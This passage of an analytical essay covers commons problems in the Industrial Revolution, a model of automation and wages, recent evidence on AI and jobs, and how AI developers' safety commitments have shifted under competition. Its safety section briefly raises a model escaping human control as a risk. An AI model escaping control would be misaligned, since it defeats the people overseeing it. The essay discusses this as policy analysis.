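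The smoke may have hurt employers as well. Hanlon (2020), in *Coal Smoke, City Growth, and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution*, found that industrial coal use substantially slowed the growth of employment and population in British cities between 1851 and 1911. More efficient use of coal would have left Britain more urbanised by 1911. If smoke did hurt employers, factory owners faced a commons problem too, since most of the benefit of a cleaner furnace would have gone to others.

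Disease spread in a similar way, because households and landlords that did without proper drains endangered their neighbours. Bradford grew from 29,000 people to 77,000 between 1801 and 1831, and Acemoglu and Johnson cite parts of Manchester where 33 privies served 7,095 people. Outbreaks of cholera and typhoid followed. Allen's account of scarce capital helps to explain why builders put up towns so cheaply, but landlords and employers kept the savings while residents suffered much of the harm, through illness. These living conditions, rather than the mechanisation of weaving, are the strongest evidence that the Industrial Revolution was wasteful as well as unequal.

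### The enclosure of common land

In the same period, Parliament was abolishing many of the original commons through enclosure, which turned open fields and shared pasture into private farms. Private ownership is a standard cure for overgrazing. On the pasture with ten herders, a single owner would raise the yearly yield from 1,000 to 3,025. But the nine herders shut out would each lose the 100 they had been earning. The owner could pay them the full 900 and still be far better off, but would not have to unless the law required it.

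Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer studied the English enclosure acts that Parliament passed between 1750 and 1830 and found that enclosure raised crop yields and made land ownership more unequal. In earlier work on open-field villages, Allen found only small gains in efficiency and concluded that enclosure mostly moved income from farmers to landowners. Economists therefore agree more about who gained from enclosure than about how much it increased food production.

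People with a legal right to the common usually received some land in exchange, but those who had used it only by custom often got nothing. Humphries has shown how much the commons mattered to the wives and children of farm labourers, who kept a cow there or gathered fuel. Wage records leave out most of this income, so a labourer's family could lose a large part of its living without any fall in the recorded wage.

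Marx believed that enclosure drove people off the land and into factories. Allen rejects this for the parliamentary enclosures, partly because poor relief paid men to stay in the countryside. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that enclosure instead made it harder for weavers whose trade had collapsed to go back to the land. Both could be true, and the second would help explain why weavers put up with such low pay for so long.

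### Why wages recovered

Allen attributes the recovery to capital catching up with technology. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new kinds of work. Railways, which spread from the 1830s, needed drivers, engineers and clerks, and later factories hired people for design, maintenance and repair. They also think that workers needed enough power to claim a share of the gains, and that they got it through the vote and trade unions.

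The timing makes politics an unlikely cause of the first wage increases. Before 1832 fewer than 10% of British men could vote, and the reform of that year mainly helped the middle class. Most working men in towns got the vote only in 1867, and those in the countryside in 1884. Unions gained secure legal standing in 1871, when real wages had already been rising for more than thirty years. Political power may have sustained the gains and improved conditions in other ways, such as limiting child labour, but nobody has measured how much it added to wages.

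The growth of new kinds of work fits the timing of wage growth better, though it began before wages took off. According to figures Crafts cites, lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. New jobs like these can raise average pay without helping the people whose work has disappeared, and they did little for the weavers of 1820.

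A simpler explanation is that workers gained little before 1830 because there was little to gain. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but Crafts estimates that steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. It added 0.2 points in the next twenty years and 0.4 in the twenty after that. Overall growth followed the same pattern:

| Growth per year | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 |
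|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 0.31% | 0.92% |
| Real wages | 0.15% | 1.01% |

Wage growth rose by 0.86 percentage points and productivity growth by 0.61, so the rise in productivity growth could account for about 70% of the rise in wage growth. Capital, new jobs and politics need to account for only the other 30%, although capital and new jobs may also have raised productivity. Slower population growth can't explain why wages grew faster, because, as Allen points out, the population grew as fast after 1860 as in the early 1800s.

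### When machines can do every task

Weavers' children could find other work because machines left so much for people to do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens to wages as that remaining work shrinks. Its model breaks all work into small tasks of differing complexity. People can do all of them, but machines can do only those below a complexity threshold that rises over time. Production needs every kind of task, so the tasks machines can't do limit total output, and people who do them are well paid.

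Let $\Phi$ be the share of tasks that machines can do and $K$ the amount of capital per worker. In one simple case of the model (where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, and a unit of capital or labour does one unit of work), output per worker and the wage are

$$Y = \frac{1}{\Phi^2/K + (1-\Phi)^2}, \qquad w = (1-\Phi)^2\,Y^2.$$

These formulas apply as long as $K$ is greater than $\Phi/(1-\Phi)$. Beyond that point, workers are no longer scarce, and a worker earns the same as a unit of capital, which here is 1. This gives:

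| Share of tasks automated | Wage if $K = 10$ | Wage if $K = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Automation first raises wages, because workers can concentrate on the tasks that only they can do. Later it lowers them, because too many workers crowd into too few tasks. More capital delays the fall and can reverse it, much as in Allen's account of Britain, but it does neither once machines can do everything.

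In the long run, wages depend on how quickly people's share of the tasks shrinks compared with how quickly capital can grow. With the values that Korinek and Suh use, capital can eventually grow by 18% a year. Wages then grow by 2% a year forever if the human share shrinks by 1% a year, by 18% if it shrinks by 9%, and by only 6% if it shrinks by 15%. If it shrinks by more than 18% a year, wages collapse. The precise figures mean little because they depend on the values chosen for the simulation, but they show that faster automation is good for wages up to a point and then bad for them.

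Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves some tasks to people indefinitely. Wages collapse, then begin to recover after about nine years as capital accumulates, in a compressed version of Engels' pause. If machines instead become able to do every task within twenty years, wages rise slightly, then collapse and stay low. Wages may not recover even with an endless supply of human tasks if production also depends on something people can't make more of, such as minerals. But if AI automates research too, technology could advance so fast that wages rise again after falling.

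Acemoglu and Johnson think new kinds of work rescued wages in the nineteenth century. Korinek and Suh doubt that this would happen with AGI, because they see new jobs as new combinations of old tasks. Writing instructions for an AI system, for example, involves deciding what you want, reading the result and judging whether it is good enough. A machine that could do each of these tasks could also do the new job. Acemoglu and Johnson's hope is more realistic for AI that falls short of AGI, and they stress that companies and governments can choose to build tools that make workers more capable instead of replacing them.

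The comparison with Britain is also weaker because rich countries no longer have the rapid population growth that contributed to Engels' pause. But machines that can do everything a worker does might have a similar effect, since each new one would compete for work like an additional person. They could also multiply much faster than people.

Korinek and Suh's model contains no commons problem. Firms' choices produce the best outcome available even when wages collapse, because a single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. In the table's first case, raising automation from 70% to 100% cuts the wage from 4.7 to 1 but raises output from 7.2 to 11, so this household gains. A worker who owned no capital would lose nearly 80% of their income.

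A government could protect such workers by limiting which tasks machines may do. In Korinek and Suh's twenty-year scenario, a planner who cared only about wages would begin to slow automation in year 14, and wages would then keep growing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost everything it could have produced.

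## What jobs, wages and profits show about AI so far

If companies are replacing too many workers with AI, the people who lose their jobs should recover only a small part of their old pay, and profits in competitive industries should fall. If companies are automating by about the right amount, those people should find comparable work and profits should rise.

Pay is a better test of over-automation than profits are. In the worked example of the layoff trap, firms automated nearly twice as much as was best for them jointly, yet their profits rose slightly. With the other numbers unchanged, profits fall below their starting level only if displaced workers recover less than about 25% of their pay. So rising profits don't rule out over-automation, although falling profits would be a bad sign.

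### Young workers in exposed jobs

Since ChatGPT came out, employment has changed most clearly for people in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, update their August 2025 study. They use records from ADP, a payroll company, for a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people full-time. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could take over or speed up.

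Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment across all ages grew by 4% even in the most exposed fifth.

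Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Young workers left or lost jobs exposed to AI less often than before, as they did other jobs. The decline is steepest where people use AI to carry out tasks rather than to help with them. Starting pay for young workers shows no clear link with exposure.

This complicates the test, because someone who is never hired has no old pay to recover and won't appear in any study of layoffs. Shops and landlords still lose that person's spending, just as they would after a layoff.

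Several things other than AI could have caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for that, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. Disrupted schooling during the pandemic, for example, may have hurt graduates. But AI may be good at exactly what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

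The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises this objection, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends had begun to diverge before ChatGPT's release. During the pandemic boom, employment in exposed jobs rose 13 points relative to other jobs by mid-2020. It has since fallen by 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, which was over by late 2022, but the other 17 need another explanation.

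Interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, look like a weaker explanation for the extra decline in entry-level hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates don't account for it. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI.

A bigger doubt is whether the pattern holds outside ADP's sample. From 2022 to 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but disagree on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's exposed jobs growing much faster than the rest. Changes in how the government weights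 the survey explain some of the difference. Some young people may also have found similar work with employers that the ADP sample misses.

South Korea shows a similar split between young and old workers. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports Bank of Korea figures showing that employment of people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 94% of the loss in industries highly exposed to AI. Those industries gained 173,000 workers in their fifties over the same period. South Korea's population is ageing, so AI is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

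### Employment as a whole

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). But hotels, restaurants and bars alone cut more than 26,000 jobs, which is hard to blame on AI. The economy has added an average of 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, compared with 166,000 a month in 2023 and 2024.

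Slow job growth is weak evidence that AI is displacing workers, because the US now needs fewer new jobs to keep up with its working-age population. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* puts the number at 40,000 a month or less, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024. Retirements and the crackdown on immigration have shrunk the workforce, which also helps lower the unemployment rate. That rate fell from 4.5% to 4% in a year. First-time claims for unemployment benefits are less distorted by the shrinking workforce, and they were at their lowest in more than 57 years.

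Even recent graduates, the group people worry about most, have not become noticeably more likely to be unemployed. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a monthly household survey that runs through August 2026 and found no significant rise in graduates' summer unemployment compared with older graduates or with young people who hadn't been to college. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included those who had stopped looking but still wanted a job, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

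That can be true alongside the ADP findings, because a graduate who hoped to write software and now works in a shop counts as employed. To judge over-automation, we need to know whether such people earn much less than they otherwise would have, which an unemployment rate doesn't measure.

California has some of the most detailed figures on job loss. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) sorts new claims for unemployment benefits by how exposed each person's last job was to AI. Through May 2026, it found no statewide surge in claims from exposed workers. Claims did rise after 2022 among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, and rose sharply among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. The tracker can't show much about the youngest workers, because many haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits.

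Older evidence on individual workers who use AI gives even less cause for alarm. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers to government records. AI use had almost no effect on their earnings or hours. The study followed people who had jobs, so it is less informative about those who couldn't get one.

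Finding a new job seems to have become harder for workers exposed to AI. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, find that since language models arrived, job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for others.

A weak hiring market may explain more of the rise in youth unemployment than AI does. Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis* reports a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that a shortage of openings added 2.9 percentage points to unemployment among 18–24-year-olds between April 2023 and late 2025. Employers' shift towards AI-related roles and more specialised skills added 1.1 points. The two causes are hard to separate, since a post that a firm leaves unfilled because AI can do the work also counts as a missing opening.

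### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

When Jack Dorsey cut nearly half of Block's staff in February 2026, the company tied the decision to AI. (IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Layoff Warning* puts the cut at 40%.) Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, said automation can compress days of work into hours, according to Tech Newsday's *AI layoffs are leading to longer job searches and lower pay*. That may well be true of some tasks, but it doesn't show that AI could do the work of so many people. A fair test would compare Block's output before and after the cut with that of similar companies that kept their staff.

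Companies have reasons besides AI to cut jobs, and they may also benefit from crediting AI for the cuts. Many hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, when the United States was adding 491,000 jobs a month, and borrowing has become more expensive since. Investors may also reward a company for talking about AI. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) reports that shares of the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced a move from footwear to AI. Some technology companies say they are cutting staff to pay for AI, which would make AI a cause of those layoffs even if it can't do the laid-off workers' jobs.

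The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) has its figures for the first eleven months of each year:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Cuts blamed on AI | – | 142,393 |

Employers blamed AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced in 2026. Black Enterprise's *Job Market Trends Show Laid-Off Workers Often Take Pay Cuts* (2026) reports 55,000 job cuts attributed to AI in the whole of 2025, so the number has more than doubled while total cuts fell by 41%. The Challenger figures can't show whether AI is destroying more jobs or employers are giving a new reason for cuts they would have made anyway.

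Even at face value, the number of job cuts blamed on AI is small. About 7.4 million Americans, or roughly 2.5 million a year, lost jobs in 2023–25 because their employer closed, moved, ran short of work or abolished their position. The cuts blamed on AI in 2026 are running at about 155,000 a year, or 6% of that annual figure. However, Challenger counts only announced cuts, so it misses companies that quietly stop hiring.

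Some companies have regretted their cuts. In a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half, 32% of hiring managers whose companies had cut jobs because of AI said they later restored the same or similar roles (UA.News, *19.1% of respondents in the US said they were asked to return*). Ford hired and promoted 350 experienced engineers after AI quality-control tools disappointed. These reversals suggest that some firms overestimated AI. The layoff trap is a different problem, in which firms automate too much even though they know exactly what AI can do.

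The 19.1% in that headline is much less believable. It comes from SHL, which sells talent assessments, and refers to people who said their employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back. If it applied to the 125 million US jobs that Black Enterprise mentions, it would mean about 24 million people, three times as many as lost jobs for any of the official reasons in three years.

### Pay after losing a job

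Official figures on pay after job loss have worsened. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers 3.3 million people who lost jobs in 2023–25 that they had held for at least three years. In January 2026 about 66% were working again, a similar share to the previous survey. But among those who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned as much as before, down from 62%. The survey includes job losses from every cause, and 19% of the workers came from manufacturing, so AI can't be the only reason.

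Goldman Sachs has tried to identify which job losses involve AI. Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) describes an October 2026 note based on more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. The bank gave each person a score based on how exposed their occupation was to AI, how much their industry used AI, and whether the employer had abolished their position. It treated the highest-scoring 30% as probably displaced by AI.

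Among people laid off since 2025, this group took about a month longer than others to find work and was about 10 percentage points more likely to be jobless a year later. Goldman found no significant difference for layoffs before 2023, which is some reason to think the score reflects AI and not just jobs that are always hard to replace. But Goldman chose the 30% figure, and it doesn't estimate how many people AI displaced. The one-year figure probably relies on extrapolation, because the latest interviews took place in January 2026, when few people laid off in 2025 had been out of work for a full year.

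Goldman's work on earlier technologies covers a much longer period. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, reports that the bank followed more than 20,000 people in two generations. When they found a new job, workers displaced by technology had lost over 3% more of their real earnings than other displaced workers. Over the next ten years their earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job.

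These are lasting losses, but they are far smaller than the 70% loss in the worked example of the layoff trap. Suppose two thirds of displaced workers find jobs at 90% of their old pay and the rest earn nothing, so the income replacement rate is 60%. With the example's other numbers unchanged, firms would still automate too much: they would automate 67% of tasks when 50% would be best for them. But they would lose only about 12% of the possible gain in profit, compared with roughly three quarters in the original example. If AI displaces people as earlier technologies did, over-automation is probably real but modest.

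In Goldman's 40 years of data, young, urban graduates lost only about half as much as other technology-displaced workers, because they changed occupations more easily. In the October note, people under 35 also get back to work sooner than older people. Yet in the ADP data, the young lose the most. This is probably because the young people in trouble are those who were never hired, since those who lose a job recover fairly well.

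Pay has also been growing slowly for people in work. US hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November 2026, the smallest increase in almost six years. With inflation above 2%, an hour's pay bought less than 1% more than a year earlier. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) finds that wages grew more slowly in occupations exposed to AI, but it also finds the same pattern, a little over half as strong, in 2015–2019, before generative AI. Part of the reason is that exposed occupations tend to pay more, so the same raise in dollars is a smaller percentage increase.

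### Spending and labour's share

If the layoff trap were operating across the whole economy, consumer spending should be weak. In late 2026 the United States seems to have the opposite problem. According to The Straits Times, strong demand, mostly from consumers and from companies investing in AI, has limited job cuts. The Federal Reserve was widely expected to raise interest rates on 9 December because inflation was above its target and rising. Central banks don't usually raise rates when people are spending too little, although inflation can also come from supply problems.

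This looks somewhat like the boom in Fornaro and Wolf's model, where investment rises first, prices go up and workers' pay lags behind. If the resemblance is more than a coincidence, demand depends heavily on companies continuing to invest in AI. Their spending currently makes up for much of the demand that might have been lost as laid-off workers spent less, and they could stop investing before wages catch up.

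Even a sharp fall in labour's share of national income would be poor evidence that firms had automated more than was in their joint interest. In the layoff trap, workers' income falls even when firms automate only up to that point, so a falling share is expected whether or not they go further. The fall would be more useful as evidence about inequality.

### Whether fears of job loss assume a fixed amount of work

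David George, a general partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published an essay in May 2026 that calls the AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy". Lichtenberg (2026) describes the essay in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history,’* and notes that the firm has invested billions in AI. George thinks the fear rests on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does leaves less for people. He argues that when something becomes cheaper, people buy more of it or find new things to want. By his count, spreadsheets eliminated about a million bookkeeping jobs in the United States and created about 1.5 million jobs for financial analysts.

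The data on total employment so far mostly support his view. He cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper in which more than 90% of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over three years, and the national figures since then have not shown mass job loss.

The argument works less well for particular occupations. If AI halves the time needed to handle a call, call centres need twice as many calls to keep all their staff. US call-centre employment is 39% below its earlier trend, according to Goldman figures reported by IBTimes UK. Goldman doesn't claim that AI alone caused the shortfall, but demand has not grown enough to offset the causes.

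George also doesn't say what happened to the bookkeepers. A country can gain half a million jobs overall while the people who lost theirs end up worse off, as Britain's handloom weavers did. Goldman's 40-year study found that workers displaced by technology tended to move into more routine jobs that needed fewer analytical skills. The layoff trap doesn't assume a fixed amount of work, since it allows for displaced workers to find better-paid jobs.

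He also responds to the ADP study, arguing that entry-level employment grew where AI assists workers. That was a reasonable reading of the earlier versions. But in the August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeat the analysis with newer data on how people use AI, and the pattern for those jobs is now mixed. They still find a decline in entry-level employment where AI does the work itself.

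### Measurements that would decide it

The most useful number would be the income replacement rate for people who lost their jobs because of AI. The official US survey of displaced workers has no question about whether AI was the reason, so Goldman had to construct a score. Adding one would help, though many workers couldn't be sure of the answer. California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work* describes a project to compare the later earnings of benefit claimants from highly exposed occupations with those of similar claimants from less exposed ones. This comparison would measure lost pay well but leave out anyone who was never hired.

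To include them, researchers would need frequent records of every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this the ideal data set, but the United States doesn't have it. Denmark's records come much closer, so the first good estimate of AI's effect on workers' total pay may come from there.

The most informative way to use profits would be to compare industries that use AI equally but differ in how many firms compete. If the layoff trap is real, firms in industries with more competitors should automate more and gain less profit from it. Listed companies already publish their profits, but the comparison also requires data on which firms use AI and how many jobs they have cut as a result. ADP's records can't provide this because the firms in them are anonymous. Falling profits in a single industry would not be enough to show the trap, because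 business may only be moving to a cheaper supplier. A call-centre company, for example, may lose money because its clients now answer calls with their own AI.

AI's effect on consumer spending is easiest to test locally. The Bay Area has had a sustained rise in unemployment claims from workers exposed to AI, so its shops and restaurants should be losing sales compared with those in similar places, unless the owners and employees of AI companies there are spending enough to make up the difference. A town that has lost a large call centre to automation would be a clearer test, since the profits probably go elsewhere.

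## How AI developers have behaved under competition

Most models of the AI race predict that developers will give up some safety under pressure from rivals. The companies' conduct partly tests this prediction. Frontier developers publish rules about when a model is too dangerous to train or release, and two of the leading companies have now added provisions about their rivals to those rules.

### Promises that depend on rivals

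OpenAI's rules require strong safeguards on any model that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. In April 2025 the company added a clause under which "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the clause quickly drew criticism.

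OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for relaxing the company's safeguards in response to a rival. The company must first confirm that the rival has released or built such a system. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change. Its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's, to "avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

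There is a reasonable argument for the clause. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model provides it, so if a rival's equally capable model helps everyone who asks, OpenAI's refusals prevent little. The argument is weaker for a model that might escape human control, because a second uncontrolled system adds to the danger from the first. The clause covers AI that can improve itself as well as weapons and hacking.

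The weakness is the rising baseline that Shulman described in his reply to Barnett. Each developer could claim that its own addition to the risk was too small to matter, even if the additions together were large. The duty to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's doesn't prevent this, since a company with much better safeguards could give up most of its advantage and still comply.

OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders could tell how often it was used. But rivals' releases also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its safety advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", and OpenAI doesn't have to announce this separately.

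Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, whatever other companies did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had committed to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

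Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) cites "a collective action problem" as the reason the company weakened its promise to pause development. If one developer paused while the rest continued, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Competition therefore weakened the promise before Anthropic had to decide whether to keep it.

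Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons besides competition for replacing its old policy: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone. Those problems would have strained the policy even without competitors, but a company with no competitors could have kept its promise by stopping development.

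The current policy replaces the promise with commitments that depend on what rivals do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
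| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers the case that worries people most, a careless rival close behind. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. Cooperating only when the others do is sensible in a stag hunt, but if every company adopted this rule, one careless developer would release all the others from their duty to delay.

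The commitments may already apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in late 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks this speedup crosses the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, Anthropic's commitments to the public now depend on how it views its rivals.

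### Time for testing

The evidence that competition has shortened safety tests is thin. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports in spring 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. In its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI said it had built automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases. Competition may have led OpenAI to test less, or automation may have made testing faster, and the length of the reviews doesn't show which. A more useful measure would be the number of dangerous abilities found after release that longer testing would have caught.

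Anthropic's testing schedule is just as hard to interpret. In October 2024, the company began to allow six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three. According to its policy changelog, the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. That may be true, but a company that just wanted to test less could have given the same explanation.

The best-documented case is from February 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *El dilema de Anthropic* (Infobae, 2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that safety staff warned Amodei that people might be able to use the model to make biological weapons. Although rivals were hurrying out their own models and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, he ordered more tests. After almost a week, the team decided that the model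 was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

The episode shows that a company can accept a short delay at an awkward moment. Amodei called the decision painful, which suggests that the pressure was real. But the test results suited Anthropic's commercial interests, so the episode doesn't show how long the company would have waited if the results had been unfavorable.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

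On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a longer delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if progress was too slow. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

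Amodei called the six-week training delay "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is so low partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

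The 14-day wait could matter more, because it applies again to every new frontier model. If Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research, the same forecasting model predicts that it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

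These estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic made a big sacrifice. If six weeks without pretraining sets its capabilities back by only a few days, it has given up only a few days of its lead. If it loses six weeks of a lead of, say, three months, the forecasters have badly underestimated how much pretraining matters. Both claims could be true only if a rival would reach the same capabilities almost as soon anyway, and in that case Anthropic would be giving up much of its lead for very little delay. A better argument for the six weeks is that Anthropic can use them for work such as strengthening its protection against model theft, which would be worth doing even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day.

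Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders also have to take the dates on trust, since they never saw the original start date and won't see when training begins. The article still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. That seems right, although the prospectus is better evidence for the delay than for its cause.

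In the meantime, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The training delay affected a model that had no customers yet. The pause on general release could cost Anthropic more, because it holds back models that the company could otherwise sell.

### Whether rivals follow

Amodei (2026) thinks that good behaviour spreads among AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". He also admits that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

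There is some evidence that AI developers imitate each other. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one in September 2023. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly an employee's access, and OpenAI then promised the same. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that neither company has given quite that much access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

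Developers give up much less by publishing a policy or admitting an inspector than by stopping work, so we can't tell from rivals' willingness to copy these measures whether they would copy a pause. Weaker rules can spread too. OpenAI adopted its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy, although nothing shows that one led to the other.

OpenAI also reported a pause in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November on the day of Amodei's announcement. The company says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also in September, but OpenAI gives no sign that the essay influenced it. OpenAI doesn't give the length of the pause or announce a delay to match Anthropic's new one.

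OpenAI asks for shared standards because it makes such decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards." To help create a common measure of progress, it also published its models' scores for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In a stag hunt, this kind of information could help companies hold back together. But a company that did not intend to hold back could also call for standards if it expected nobody to agree on them.

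In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's September proposal to slow the AI race, but he doubts that any of the three should set the pace. He argues that Anthropic was winning when Amodei, its chief executive, made the proposal, and that a slowdown that preserves the current order benefits the leader. That is a good reason to want someone else to write and enforce the rules. But it is weak evidence about whether a slower pace would be better for everyone else, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI, which Karpf thinks was losing, also paused.

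Restraint by some companies can also slow others that don't want to slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans' work. Trailing companies can, for example, train on the leaders' outputs or use methods the leaders have already proved. If US companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. But if US companies limited their own computing power, they would lose part of their lead.

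By this reasoning, Anthropic's pause on general release should slow its followers more than its training delay does. The pause probably has much less effect on OpenAI, which relies more on its own research.

### Models that stay inside the company

Public releases are a poor guide to how fast these companies are progressing, because they have more powerful models internally than the ones they sell. Including Anthropic's internal models raises the estimated speed-up in its progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. It also rules out the argument that progress had not sped up apart from one jump, which thezvi points out someone could make from the public models alone.

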